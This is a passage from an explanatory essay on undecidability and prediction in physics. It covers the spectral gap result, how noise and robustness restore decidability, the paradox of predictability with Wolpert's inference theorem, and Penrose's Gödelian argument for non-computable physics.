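Undecidability can also come from unlimited size. A material's spectral gap is the difference in energy between its lowest-energy state and the next one, and much of its behaviour at low temperatures depends on whether a gap remains as the material gets larger. In *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015) constructed a quantum model for each input to a universal Turing machine, with particles on an L × L grid that interact only with their neighbours, by the same rule everywhere. If the machine halts, every large enough grid has a gap of at least 1, and if it never halts, there is no gap in the limit of infinite size. Nothing moves in this model, so the lowest-energy state must contain the machine's whole run, as a quantum superposition of all its steps. A non-repeating tile pattern, similar to Berger's, marks out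 squares of increasing size, which have room for increasingly long runs. If the machine halts, every square big enough for the complete run adds a little energy, and the total grows without limit as the grid grows. A separate, much simpler state then has the lowest energy, with a gap above it. For any given L, a program can calculate the gap to any precision, since it depends only on a finite table of numbers. But no program can calculate, for every model, how large L must be before the gap appears, so a simulated material may look gapless at every size anyone tries and then change abruptly at a larger one. Cubitt and colleagues call their models "highly artificial", partly because each particle needs an enormous number of possible states, and they note that physicists may still be able to settle particular cases. Perales-Eceiza and colleagues report that others have since extended the result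 from grids to chains of particles.

### What a program can still work out

In all the moving systems above, a program can still work out what will happen within a given time. The billiard ball takes longer over some steps than others, but Miranda and Ramos require the duration of each step to be computable, so a program can follow the machine and calculate where the ball will be after an hour or a thousand years. In Penrose's universes, by contrast, no program can compute every step.

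Many long-run questions are easy as well. Moore's statement that "virtually any question" about his systems' long-term behaviour is undecidable applies to all the starting states taken together. A universal machine can run a program that stops at once, or one that prints 0, 1, 0, 1 forever, and we can easily work out what the corresponding particle will do. We could also work out the entire future of Moore's row of zeros after following it for a few steps.

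The theorems don't cover typical starting states either. In the version of Moore's square with gaps, the points that represent rows of digits have a total area of zero. A particle that starts at a random place therefore almost certainly represents no configuration of the machine, and the particle's path may depend on how the builder chose to fill the gaps. It could be easy or very hard to work out whether the particle ever reaches the "halted" region, and the undecidability of the halting problem doesn't settle which.

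## Do the undecidability results survive noise and limited precision?

Moore's particle can simulate any computer because its position, specified to infinite precision, stores an endless tape. Perales-Eceiza and colleagues point out that no experiment gives direct access to infinite precision or to the other infinities on which undecidability depends, such as unlimited time. Noise removes the infinite precision, which often makes the question decidable again, though answering it may still take a great deal of computation.

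### How much tape fits in one coordinate?

Suppose a position between 0 and 1 stores the tape, and random disturbances shift it by about 10⁻¹⁰ at every step. On a track one metre long, that is about the width of an atom. Nobody can reliably distinguish positions closer together than this, so there are about 10¹⁰ distinguishable positions. Since log₂(10¹⁰) is about 33, the position holds about 33 readable bits. Reducing the noise a thousandfold would add only ten more bits.

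Moore's coding holds fewer symbols, because it leaves gaps between the points that represent tapes. Each symbol takes up one base-3 digit, and 3²¹ is about 10¹⁰, so at a precision of 10⁻¹⁰ each of his two coordinates holds about 21 symbols. If the machine writes a 1, moves 21 squares away and comes back, each step of the return triples distances in the coordinate that stores the 1. A disturbance of 10⁻¹⁰ therefore grows to about 1, and the machine may read a 0 instead. In effect, the machine has a tape of about 42 squares. A machine with a fixed amount of tape has only finitely many configurations, so a program can always determine whether it halts.

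### Long-run statistics

Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2012) proved a much more general result in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics*. In their model, a computable function f sends the state x to f(x), and noise then moves it to a random point nearby. The present state no longer fixes the next one, so they study probabilities, specifically the fraction of time the system spends in each region in the long run. Without noise, there are computable maps of an interval for which no program can compute the statistics of any steady pattern the system might settle into.

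With noise, the statistics of every such pattern become computable if the states stay within a bounded region and the noise spreads the state evenly over a ball of radius ε around f(x). Other kinds of noise also work if they have a computable probability density. The result holds for almost every ε above zero, however small. The proof relies on noise keeping different steady patterns well apart, so that a bounded region has room for only finitely many of them and a program can find them all by searching.

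The calculation is fast only under further conditions. If the noisy system has a single steady pattern and f is computable in polynomial time, the running time is at most polynomial in 1/α, where α is the permitted error, so each extra decimal digit can multiply the time by a fixed factor. If the noise is Gaussian and f is easy to integrate, the time grows only polynomially with the number of digits, once the permitted error is smaller than the noise. At that scale the noise blurs any detail that f produces, and the Gaussian bell curve is easy to calculate with. Both bounds treat the noise level ε as fixed, so the running time may rise steeply as the noise gets weaker.

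Gaussian noise also makes the original reachability question trivial. It can move the state anywhere in one step, though usually with tiny probability, so the system will eventually enter every region of positive size with probability 1. The only interesting question left is how often it enters each region.

The guaranteed time for the system to settle can be extremely long. On an interval of length 1 with noise of size 0.1, a jump from one end to the other is ten standard deviations, so the guaranteed time is of the order of e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹ steps. A program can calculate the effect of that many steps without simulating each one. One noisy step acts on a probability curve approximately like multiplication by a matrix, and squaring the matrix 73 times gives the effect of 2⁷³ steps, which is more than enough.

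Repeated squaring saves time but uses a lot of memory for such large powers. *Tight space-noise tradeoffs in computing the ergodic measure* (Braverman, Rojas and Schneider, 2015) replaces the power with a polynomial of much lower degree that has nearly the same effect. If f is smooth and easy to compute, the resulting algorithm needs memory polynomial in log(1/ε) + log log(1/δ), where δ is the permitted error. The paper also proves that no algorithm can handle every such system with much less memory than this sum. A system with noise ε can simulate a computer with about log₂(1/ε) bits of memory, so computing the system's statistics is at least as hard as predicting what that computer will do.

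### The space-bounded Church–Turing thesis

Braverman, Schneider and Rojas (2015), in *Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems*, proposed that memory limits every closed physical system in a similar way. They define a system's memory as the largest amount of information it can carry from one step to the next:

M = max I(Xₜ; Xₜ₊₁)

Here Xₜ is the state at time t, and I is Shannon's mutual information, which measures how much one can learn about either state from the other. The maximum is over all probability distributions for the present state. A system with N possible states has a memory of at most log₂ N bits. For Gaussian noise of size ε on an interval of length 1, M is of order log(1/ε). If ε is 10⁻¹⁰, M is at most about 31 bits, close to the rough estimate of 33.

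According to the thesis, a system with memory s can solve only problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory polynomial in s, even if the system runs forever. Unlimited time doesn't help because a computer with s bits of memory has only 2ˢ states, so a deterministic one must stop or start repeating itself within 2ˢ steps. The thesis would follow from a companion claim, the Simulation Assertion, that a Turing machine can compute the system's long-run behaviour to n binary digits with memory polynomial in s + log n.

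Both claims are postulates about nature. The theorems behind the memory bounds cover bounded systems with a fixed number of dimensions, Gaussian noise and a smooth, easily computed law. *Tight space-noise tradeoffs in computing the ergodic measure* leaves open how much memory is needed under other kinds of noise. The Simulation Assertion could fail for a system with little memory if the noise itself were hard to compute. Quantum computers with polynomial memory can solve only problems that ordinary computers can also solve with polynomial memory, so they are not an obvious counterexample.

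### Questions with robust answers

Another approach keeps the law exact and considers only questions whose answers stay the same under any small enough disturbance. Researchers define this robustness in different ways, and how far a result applies to real noise depends on the definition.

*Deciding Robust Instances of an Escape Problem for Dynamical Systems* (Neumann, 2025) asks whether repeatedly applying a continuous function f ever takes a given point out of a closed set A. A program trying to answer this receives the function, the set and the point as approximations, which it can refine to any precision. A case is robust if every sufficiently similar case has the same answer. For example, suppose A is the interval from −1 to 1 and the point starts at ½. If f(x) = x/2, the point moves towards 0, and no slight change in f can make it escape. If f(x) = x, the point stays at ½ forever, but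 changing f slightly to f(x) = x + 0.000001 would eventually push it out, so this case isn't robust.

Neumann's algorithm covers the point's path with small cubes. If all the cubes that could contain the point at some step lie outside A, the point escapes. If the cubes covering the whole path lie inside A, and f sends every point in them to a point in one of them, the point can never escape. If the program can't confirm either, it tries again with smaller cubes. It halts with the right answer in every robust case, and no correct program halts in any other case. There are robust cases arbitrarily close to every case. But the theorem gives no bound on how long the program will run, and while it is still running, nobody can tell from the approximations whether the case is robust.

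The algorithm also helps with a question Penrose asked in *The Emperor's New Mind*, whether the Mandelbrot set is computable. This is the set of complex numbers c for which z stays bounded if we start at z = 0 and keep replacing z with z² + c. Peter Hertling showed in 2004 that the set is computable if a conjecture about such maps, the density of hyperbolicity, is true. Neumann gives another proof.

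In *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems*, Blanc (2026) allows a disturbance of up to ε at every step, in whatever direction helps the system reach its target. A system is robust if, whenever it can reach a target for every ε above zero, it can also reach that target with no disturbance. For a robust system in a bounded space, reachability is decidable. If the system reaches the target, running it will confirm this. If it doesn't, then for some small enough ε the disturbed system can't reach the target either, and a program can confirm that by dividing the space into finitely many cells.

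A system is *polynomially* robust if, for some polynomial q, disturbances of size 2^(−q(n)) do not change the answer to any question of length n. Earlier work had shown that reachability is then in PSPACE if the law is easy to compute and limits how fast errors can grow. Blanc proved that it is also as hard as any problem in PSPACE, which makes it PSPACE-complete. The proof stores a tape of S squares in base 4, using 1 and 3 for the symbols and 0 for a blank, so that different configurations are at least 4^(−(S+1)) apart. The disturbances over a whole run must add up to too little to bridge this gap. The permitted disturbance therefore shrinks to zero as S grows without limit, so the proof establishes PSPACE-hardness but not undecidability.

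Even a polynomially robust system may need more precision than any laboratory could provide. For a tape of only 100 squares, the disturbances in Blanc's proof must be smaller than 10⁻²⁷⁰. *Measuring robustness of dynamical systems* (2023) explains that precision in these systems corresponds to a computer's memory, and the length of a trajectory to its running time. Reachability is in P for systems that meet a similar robustness condition on trajectory length.

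Abou El Wafa and Platzer (2026), in *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability*, build robustness into the language for stating claims. They study hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches, as in a car with a digital brake controller. The conclusion to be proved must use strict inequalities, such as x > 0, while the assumptions must use weak ones, such as x ≥ 0. A controller can't test whether x is exactly v, but it can test whether x is within 0.1 of v. As a result, a claim that is true in one state is also true in all states close enough to that one, and nobody has to choose a margin of error.

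They proved that their calculus can prove every valid claim of this kind that a system can reach a goal, even with no limit on how long the system may run. A search through all possible proofs will therefore eventually confirm any valid claim of this kind, but it may run forever on an invalid one. The theorem does not cover claims that a system stays safe however many times it repeats a loop. Such claims can express statements about all whole numbers, and no proof system can prove every true statement of that kind without also proving false ones.

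### When memory can grow

Noise disrupts a simulated Turing machine less when the system's space is unbounded. In *Robust Non-Computability of Dynamical Systems and Computability of Robust Dynamical Systems*, Graça and Zhong (2023) constructed such a system in three dimensions. It codes the machine's tape as whole numbers instead of fractions, so different configurations are at least 1 apart. If the state is within ¼ of a configuration, the next step reduces the error by at least a fixed proportion. No program can compute the set of starting points from which the system settles into its halted state, and the same is true of every system with a sufficiently similar law.

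Graça and Zhong consider a small permanent change in the law, not random noise. The same error correction would also work with a small random disturbance at every step if none exceeded a certain size, but Gaussian noise would eventually produce one that did. But they also prove that, in a bounded part of the plane, a program can compute these sets for every system whose overall pattern of trajectories stays the same under small changes in the law.

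In 2012 Braverman and colleagues conjectured that non-computability is never robust in finite-dimensional systems. The three-dimensional example shows that the conjecture must be restricted to bounded spaces, at least for small changes in the law. An unbounded space provides infinite memory, but storing even a short tape takes an enormous distance. To encode a tape of 100 binary symbols, the system needs whole numbers up to about 2¹⁰⁰. If neighbouring numbers were one atom's width apart, the track would have to be about 13,000 light years long.

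Storing a tape in many separate parts, as ordinary computers do, takes far fewer resources, because a tape twice as long needs only about twice as many parts. In *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization*, Gács studies grids of cells in which every cell may go wrong at every step with a small probability ε. The cells have to correct errors all the time, because if the grid only ran two copies and compared them now and then, errors would build up in both copies between comparisons.

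Andrei Toom found a simple way to do this on a two-dimensional grid. Each cell takes the majority value among itself and its neighbours to the north and east. Suppose errors have produced an island of 1s surrounded by 0s. A cell at the island's north-eastern corner has 0s to its north and east, so it changes to 0, and the island wears away from that corner however large it is. If ε is small enough, an infinite grid can preserve one bit forever, but a finite grid always loses it eventually because enough errors will happen at once.

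For computation, Gács describes a three-dimensional version in which a grid of identical copies replaces each cell of a one-dimensional computer. At each step, Toom's rule repairs every grid, then the computer's own rule acts along the lines connecting the grids. If the computer has N cells and runs for L steps, the number of copies of each cell needs to grow only as (log NL)², so increasing NL from a million to a trillion quadruples the number of copies. Throughout the run, the chance that a given cell is wrong stays below a fixed multiple of ε.

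Gács also proved that a single row of cells can protect its information in this way. The cells form blocks that act as the cells of a more reliable automaton, whose cells form larger blocks, and so on. According to *Simulation of Gacs' Automaton* (Masumori, Sinapayen and Ikegami, 2024), the design is so large and complicated that very few people have managed to simulate it.

If a machine can keep adding cells, noise alone doesn't make its long-run behaviour decidable. Heat may still limit its size, because every cell produces heat as it corrects errors, and a solid block's volume grows faster than the surface through which the heat can escape. Gács concludes that nobody could build an arbitrarily large three-dimensional version.

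### From undecidable to costly

Noise most clearly removes undecidability in a system with a few coordinates, a bounded space and a fixed amount of noise. For example, the long-run statistics of a smooth version of Moore's map are computable with noise of 10⁻¹⁰ in each of its two coordinates, but a straightforward calculation would divide the square into about 10²⁰ cells. Storing one eight-byte number per cell would take 800 million terabytes, and each tenfold reduction in the noise would multiply this by 100. Some algorithms use less memory, but they may take far longer to run.

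Some quantum problems change in the same way. In a non-local game, two players who can't communicate answer a referee's questions using entangled particles. No algorithm can approximate the players' best chance of winning in every such game. Perales-Eceiza and colleagues report that with a particular kind of noise in the shared particles, the problem is in NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a machine can check in exponential time. They consider it an important open question which other undecidability results survive natural noise.

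Limiting a system's size can also make a question decidable, even without noise. In the spectral gap problem, for example, the gap of a finite sample can be computed, though the computation required may grow very quickly with the sample's size. Only questions that allow unlimited memory remain undecidable, such as whether an error-correcting computer that can always add more cells will ever finish its program.

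## Can a predictor inside the world foresee everything in it?

The undecidable questions in the last two sections all involve something unlimited, such as time, memory or precision. A forecaster who is part of the world can fail to predict something much simpler. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red lamp and a green lamp. Someone feeds the box a forecast of which lamp it will light, and the box lights the other one. Building it would take only a switch and a few wires.

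If the laws are deterministic, someone who knew them and the complete present state, and could calculate without limit, should be able to work out which lamp will light. But the forecast she enters into the box completely determines which lamp lights, and any forecast she enters will be false. This conflict is called the paradox of predictability.

### A function with no fixed point

Let p be the forecast given to the box and f(p) what the box then does. The forecast is right only if f(p) = p, that is, if p is a fixed point of f. Here f(red) = green and f(green) = red, so f has no fixed point and any forecast given to the box is wrong. Better data and faster computers don't help, because they don't change f.

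But no contradiction ever occurs in the world. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) suppose that the forecaster must commit itself by a set time and gives a default answer if it can't find a correct one. If the default is "red", the forecaster says "red" and the green lamp lights. Everyone, including the forecaster, can know this in advance. The forecaster could even write "green" on a slip of paper that never reaches the box, and be right. But if it gave the box that answer, the red lamp would light instead.

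### Forecasts that make themselves true

Most reactions to a forecast are milder than the box's. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a published forecast can be right even though people react to it, as long as their reaction varies continuously with the forecast.

Suppose that people are less keen to vote if they expect a high turnout, and that after a published forecast of p the turnout is:

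r(p) = 0.8 − 0.4p

Suppose that when a pollster forecasts a turnout of p, the actual turnout is 0.8 − 0.4p. If she announces 70%, only 52% vote, and if she announces 50%, 60% vote. Her forecast is right only if p = 0.8 − 0.4p, which gives p = 0.8/1.4, or about 57%.

Such a forecast, a p for which r(p) = p, exists whenever r is continuous and maps shares between 0 and 1 to shares in the same range. The difference r(p) − p can't be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1, so it must be zero at some p from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to forecasts of several quantities at once.

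The pollster can find the right number by feeding each answer back into r. Starting from 0.8, she gets 0.48, 0.608, 0.557 and 0.577, and each step cuts the error by 60%. In practice, the hard part is finding out what r is.

The box avoids this result because its response to the forecast is discontinuous. Suppose it is given a probability p that green will light, and lights green if p is below ½ and red otherwise. The true probability of green is then 1 when p is below ½ and 0 otherwise, so it never equals p. If the box instead lit green at random with probability 1 − p, the forecast ½ would be correct.

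There can also be several fixed points. Rummens and Cuypers imagine a "fatalist" device that always does what the forecast says, so every forecast is right and the forecaster is in effect choosing the outcome. A bank run can work in a similar way if depositors would withdraw their money after a trusted forecast of collapse but leave it in the bank after a trusted forecast of survival.

### The argument from 1950 to 1966

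The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a machine can't completely predict its own future, even in classical physics. One of his reasons was that a machine can't hold a full, up-to-date description of itself that includes its own act of describing. He also used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that a computer can't always foretell whether it will be able to answer a later question about the consistency of its own information. Rummens and Cuypers reply that one could build a predictor that answers all such mathematical questions with an error message, a response that is easy to foresee.

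A machine that can't work out its own next state may still have only one possible next state, so Popper's conclusion that the world is not deterministic doesn't follow.

In 1960, Donald MacKay supposed for the sake of argument that the brain is as mechanical as a clock. An observer might then correctly forecast a woman's choice, as long as she doesn't hear the forecast. If she does, her brain changes, and the forecast was based on its earlier state. The observer could try to allow for this, as the pollster does. But MacKay argued that the adjusted forecast would be correct only if she believed it, so she would not be mistaken to reject it. He called her choice "logically indeterminate" until she makes it, and thought this left room for free will in a deterministic world.

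Rummens and Cuypers object that MacKay counts a forecast of a person's action as true only if it would stay true whether or not she heard and believed it. This requirement is too strict because, in a deterministic world, there is a fact about what she will hear and what she will then do, even though her action depends partly on what she hears.

In 1965 Michael Scriven gave a version of the argument in which nobody has to be told the forecast. The person choosing has the same data and computing power as the forecaster, so she can work out the forecast herself and do the opposite. Scriven took this to show an essential unpredictability in human behaviour.

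Lewis and Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven's argument needs both the forecaster and the chooser to finish their calculations in time. The forecaster has to work out what the chooser will do, which depends on the chooser's calculation of what the forecaster will predict, and so on. Either might succeed with enough of a head start, but nothing guarantees that both will have enough time in the same case. This is a good reply to Scriven, but it doesn't help against Ismael's box, which has nothing to calculate and only has to read the forecast.

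### Inside and outside forecasters

Rummens and Cuypers revived the debate by separating a forecaster inside the universe from an imaginary one outside it. If U₀ is the state of the universe at the start, the laws fix both the inside forecast P and the later act A:

P = g(U₀), A = h(U₀)

An inside forecaster also needs P = A, but the first two equations already fix both quantities, so this third one may be false. An outside forecaster can set P* = h(U₀), where P* is a separate forecast that is not an event in the universe.

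This explains why ordinary forecasts often work. Astronomers calculating Jupiter's orbit are physically connected to Jupiter too, but their calculations have a negligible effect on it, so they can predict it almost as an outsider would.

Rummens and Cuypers don't think that the paradox counts against determinism, or that being unpredictable makes anyone free. A machine can act contrary to forecasts without being free, and a man who helps his neighbour mend a shed, just as everyone expected, may be acting freely. They suggest, more modestly, that people have what they call "take-it-or-leave-it control". Even in a deterministic world, people can consider a forecast of their own behaviour and reject it, for example if they discover that someone made it to manipulate them. Rummens and Cuypers conjecture that this control is an essential part of free will, but don't develop the argument.

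Ismael gives another reason why determinism doesn't imply that anyone inside the world could predict it perfectly. What happens here in an hour may depend on light that is still on its way, and because no signal travels faster than light, an observer here can't yet know about it. Even in Newtonian physics, a list of past events fixes the future only if one adds that nothing else exists, which no amount of observation can establish.

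These limits on complete foresight are real, but a forecaster facing the box would fail even if we let the forecaster know everything, as Rummens and Cuypers do. The explanation that works here, also from Ismael, is that the forecast is itself one of the causes of the event.

She sees a useful side to this. If I ask myself what I am about to decide, any answer I settle on will be correct, so a decision is like a forecast that makes itself true. On her view, the past determines what we do only through our decisions, and we can still defy any forecast that someone reveals to us. She does not present this as a full theory of free will.

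Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, thinks the paradox supports the Humean view of laws, on which laws summarise everything that ever happens rather than make it happen. The laws then depend partly on what the box will do, much as whether a play is a tragedy depends on its whole story, so a forecaster can't know them beforehand. Dorst also reports that Garrett and Joaquin (2021) see nothing to explain, since delivering a correct forecast to a working box is logically impossible.

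They seem to be nearly right. Dorst accepts that a perfect forecaster and the box can exist in the same world if the forecast never reaches the box. Only a correct forecast that reaches the box remains impossible, and the missing fixed point explains why on any account of what laws are.

### Is the halting problem behind the paradox?

Victor Gijsbers argued in 2021 that the real source of the paradox is Turing's halting theorem. Takács explains the argument in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*. Suppose a device can run the forecaster's algorithm on a description of itself and then do the opposite of what it predicts. The device defeats the forecaster without being told the forecast, even if the forecaster is outside the universe.

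Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, replies that Gijsbers's example is correct but artificial, and that other examples contain nothing undecidable. The lamp box, for instance, has two possible inputs, and it is easy to list what it does with each. Rummens concedes that the idea of an outside forecaster is not well defined and might be better dropped.

The two arguments prove different things. Gijsbers shows that every forecasting algorithm gets some device wrong. But a forecaster with a different algorithm may predict that device easily, for example by running the first algorithm and reversing its answer. The lamp box defeats all forecasters, whatever algorithm they use, but only if they have to give it their forecast.

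A program can correctly predict its own next output, for example by printing "my next output will be 1" and then printing 1. Takács therefore goes too far in concluding that nobody can ever predict a deterministic system, even in principle. Svozil (2009), in *Indeterminism and Randomness Through Physics*, illustrates the halting proof with a program that does the opposite of its forecast, but warns that it would be "misleading and absurd" to conclude that prediction is impossible in all cases or that the steps are not deterministic.

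Takács hopes to remove an obstacle to free will by refuting "scientific determinism", but defines the term to include predictability, so refuting it does not refute ordinary determinism. Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, argues that the paradox implies nothing about determinism or about how predictable deterministic systems are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that determinism alarms people because it means the distant past fixes what they do, and that this would alarm them whether or not any demon could predict their actions.

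### Does free choice need a non-computable law?

Penrose thought that a non-computable law might remove the conflict between strong determinism and our ability to calculate what we will do and then do something else. In a passage from *The Emperor's New Mind* that Calude and colleagues quote, he admitted to feeling "somewhat uneasy" about this solution and expected the true one to be more subtle.

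The lamp box shows that the conflict doesn't require a non-computable law. A short program can simulate the forecaster and the box together. It prints "forecast: red", then "lamp: green", and stops. Everything in this simulated world is determined and computable, and the box can still, without contradiction, make every forecast it receives false.

Someone else can also make a correct forecast and keep it hidden. A friend might work out what Penrose would order for dinner, seal the answer in an envelope and open it after the meal.

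People can't hide a forecast from themselves so easily, and this case worried Penrose. But a computable world can still avoid a contradiction between the forecast and what the person does. The calculation might not finish in time, since it has to include the person doing it. Calude and colleagues prove that a universal predictor is too slow for some tasks, including predicting some of its own quickest actions. The calculation might also finish but be wrong, because it left out how the person would react to the result. Or the person might see the result and not want to do anything else.

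A non-computable law wouldn't reliably prevent prediction either. Such a law can still have many cases that are easy to compute, and a person's next meal might be one of them. In 1972 Richard Boyd used non-computable laws to separate determinism from predictability. Dorst argues that such laws can't explain why forecasters fail in worlds whose laws are computable, and that even a non-computable law might have good computable approximations over short periods. Extra computing power wouldn't defeat the lamp box, because a forecaster who could solve the halting problem would still have to say "red" or "green".

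According to notes by Rudy Rucker, which Calude and colleagues quote, the logician Kurt Gödel held that a complete theory of human behaviour should be possible, but that a mischievous person who learned it could refute it by acting against it. He concluded that the theory exists and that "no mischievous person will learn it". He compared this with time travel, which he thought was possible, though he believed nobody would ever manage to kill their past self.

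Gödel's conclusion is too strong. "It lights whichever lamp the forecast doesn't name" is a complete and correct theory of the lamp box, and it would remain true even if it were fed to the box. A mischievous person could likewise learn a true theory of her own behaviour. But she can't have a correct forecast of a particular act while she is still able and determined to do the opposite.

The comparison with time travel is also imperfect. Ismael explains that if someone travels back to kill his grandfather, something has to stop him, such as a jammed gun, and the starting conditions of the universe have to guarantee this. The box requires no such guarantee, because the forecast can be wrong.

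More helpfully, Gödel also saw no conflict between free will and knowing exactly what one will do, because "one does not deliberately do the opposite of what one wants". If a woman wants coffee and reads a forecast that she will order coffee, she can order it and make the forecast true. That forecast is a fixed point, meaning that it stays correct after she reads it, whereas the mischievous person has no fixed point because they would defy any forecast they read.

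### Wolpert's theorem

David Wolpert proved a more general limit, which doesn't need a device that defies forecasts. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, treats prediction, observation and memory in the same way. U is the set of all histories of the universe that the laws allow. For each history u in U:

- X(u) is how someone sets up the device, including the question they ask it.
- Y(u) is the device's answer, 1 for yes and −1 for no.
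- Γ(u) is the quantity in question, such as the state of the sky at noon.

The device *infers* Γ if, for every possible value γ, some setup x guarantees a correct answer to "is Γ equal to γ?". That is, in every history u where X(u) = x, the answer Y(u) is 1 if Γ(u) = γ and −1 otherwise.

Every device fails to infer something. To prove this, let Γ be the device's own answer, Y, and let γ be −1. The device is then asked "is your answer no?" To be correct, it would have to answer yes exactly when it answers no, which is impossible.

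The question can also be phrased as one about the future. Assume that the device answers at 11 o'clock and that the laws are reversible, so different states never merge. Let G be the set of all states of the universe at 11 in which the device displays "yes", and let H be the set of states they become by noon. Suppose we ask the device whether the universe will be outside H at noon. If it answers yes, the universe will be inside H, and if it answers no, the universe will be outside H, so either answer is wrong.

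The proof assumes nothing about chaos, quantum mechanics, the speed of light or the limits of Turing machines. It holds even if U is finite, and even if someone wrote the correct answer into the device's program beforehand. The definition also counts answers that are right by accident. The proof applies to a team of devices too, since the whole team counts as one device with one final answer.

Wolpert says his result proves Laplace wrong in a limited sense, since even a deterministic universe can't contain an intellect that reliably predicts everything about it. Laplace never said that his intelligence was part of the universe, so it may be fairer to say that Wolpert shows only that it can't be inside the universe it predicts.

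The theorem rules out only a device that is guaranteed to be right about every quantity, including its own answers. A device could still forecast eclipses perfectly, or be right about nearly everything. Wolpert also proves that for any single quantity, some possible device infers it. He rejects an older claim that a forecast can never allow for the effect of someone learning it, because engineers who design adaptive control systems deal with such effects successfully.

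A second theorem concerns predictors that try to predict each other. Wolpert (2017) explains it in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* with two people, Bob and Alice. We ask Bob whether Alice is answering yes, and at the same time ask Alice whether Bob is answering no. If Bob is right, their answers are the same. If Alice is right, their answers are different. So at least one of them is wrong, however clever they are.

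This theorem also assumes that the two devices are "distinguishable", meaning that any setup of one is possible together with any setup of the other, so someone could ask both questions at once. Among any number of devices that are all distinguishable from one another, at most one can infer all the others. If the laws or the starting conditions rule out certain pairs of setups, two devices may be able to infer each other.

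## Does human mathematical understanding show that physics is not computable?

Penrose expects physics to be non-computable mainly because of mathematics, not free choice. He thinks Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that mathematicians can do something no computer program can. Since mathematicians have physical brains, he concludes that some law of physics is not computable. The philosopher John Lucas made the first half of this argument famous in 1961, though Copeland and colleagues report that the logician Emil Post had anticipated it by 1921.

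Call a procedure sound if it never endorses a false statement. The whole argument then runs as follows:

1. For any procedure that mathematicians could know to be sound, there is a truth that the procedure misses and they can see.
2. So their understanding doesn't come from a procedure they could know to be sound.
3. It doesn't come from a computable procedure they couldn't know to be sound, either.
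4. It comes from their brains, which obey the laws of physics.
5. So some of those laws are not computable.

### How to find a truth that a procedure misses

Penrose's argument needs only statements that a particular computation never halts. Fermat's last theorem is one of these, because a program could search for a counterexample and halt if it found one.

Suppose A is a sound program for proving such statements. We give it a program p and an input x, and it halts only if it has established that p never halts on x. Let k be a program that takes the text of any program, uses A to check whether that program runs forever on its own text, and halts exactly when A does. If k halted when run on its own text, A would have established that this run never halts, which would be false. Since A is sound, the run must go on forever, and A can't establish that it does.

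Anyone who knows that A is sound can follow this reasoning and learn a truth that A can't establish. We could add that truth to A, but the same reasoning would then give us another truth that the improved program can't establish.

All this is correct, but it proves only that *if* A is sound, k runs forever on its own text, and a program can prove that too. To prove more than the program can, mathematicians have to know that A is sound, and it is far from obvious that they could know this about their own reasoning.

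### Why Penrose looks to quantum collapse

If Penrose's argument works, chance can't supply what computers lack. Calude and colleagues cite a classical result that letting a machine toss coins doesn't change which functions it can compute. An endless series of coin tosses is almost certainly non-computable, but it doesn't help anyone determine which programs halt. Penrose therefore needs a law whose outcomes are non-computable and useful. Such a law could be deterministic, like the laws of his invented universes.

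He places it in the collapse of the quantum state. The Schrödinger equation describes how a quantum system changes between measurements, and it often leads to a superposition of several alternatives. When someone measures the system, they find only one of them, and textbook quantum mechanics gives only the probability of each. Penrose thinks that collapse is a real process, which happens without any observer once the alternatives differ enough in how their mass is arranged. A superposition of two arrangements would last for roughly:

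τ ≈ ħ/E_G

Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements. A larger difference means a faster collapse. For a collapse to take a fortieth of a second, for example, E_G would have to be about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules.

The formula is computable, and it gives only the time of the collapse. The non-computable part would have to be the choice of which alternative survives, and Penrose has no equation for that. He thinks random disturbances from the surroundings would hide the effect in most matter. But he and Stuart Hameroff proposed that microtubules, tiny tubes inside nerve cells, could protect superpositions for long enough, and that collapses coordinated across large areas of the brain could then affect the connections between cells.

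Penrose accepted in 2012 that his proposal would require far more quantum coherence at body temperature than physicists expect from standard calculations, though he found some preliminary experiments on microtubules encouraging. Even if better experiments confirmed the coherence, they wouldn't show that the process was non-computable, because a Turing machine can simulate ordinary quantum systems of this kind, although it may do so extremely slowly.

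Penrose's claim is about what brains can do as well as what they experience. The philosopher John Searle thought that a computer might simulate a brain without being conscious, but Penrose thinks that a computer could not even simulate the brain. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) therefore groups his argument with others claiming that consciousness goes beyond anything a Turing machine can do.

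### Do mathematicians know that they are sound?

Turing discussed the argument in 1948, long before Lucas. He pointed out that it "rests essentially on the condition that the machine must not make mistakes", and that intelligence doesn't require infallibility. Human mathematicians make mistakes. Penrose replies that they can correct their mistakes, and that what matters is the ideal of truth against which they measure their work.

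But machines can correct mistakes too. Much like the forecaster in Penrose's first universe, a program can start by classifying every program as running forever, then correct the classification of any that halts. It eventually gives the right answer about each program, but nobody can always tell which of its answers are final. Penrose's argument therefore requires mathematicians not only to correct their errors but also to be able to know, at some point, that their methods need no further correction.

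Calude and colleagues tried to answer Turing by modelling a fallible machine as one that tosses coins, since Gödel's theorem still applies to such machines. But their reply doesn't cover the program that revises its answers, because that program doesn't toss coins.

Mathematicians have sometimes been wrong about the soundness of their methods. Gottlob Frege derived arithmetic from axioms that he took to be basic laws of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction. If people can misjudge a short list of axioms, they could easily misjudge a complete description of a brain. Penrose says that the size of the procedure doesn't matter in principle, just as Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes covers primes too big to write down. But a proof about all primes relies on a simple property they share. A brain's procedure might have no simple property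 that would let us prove it sound, even if every step of a published proof has to be simple and convincing.

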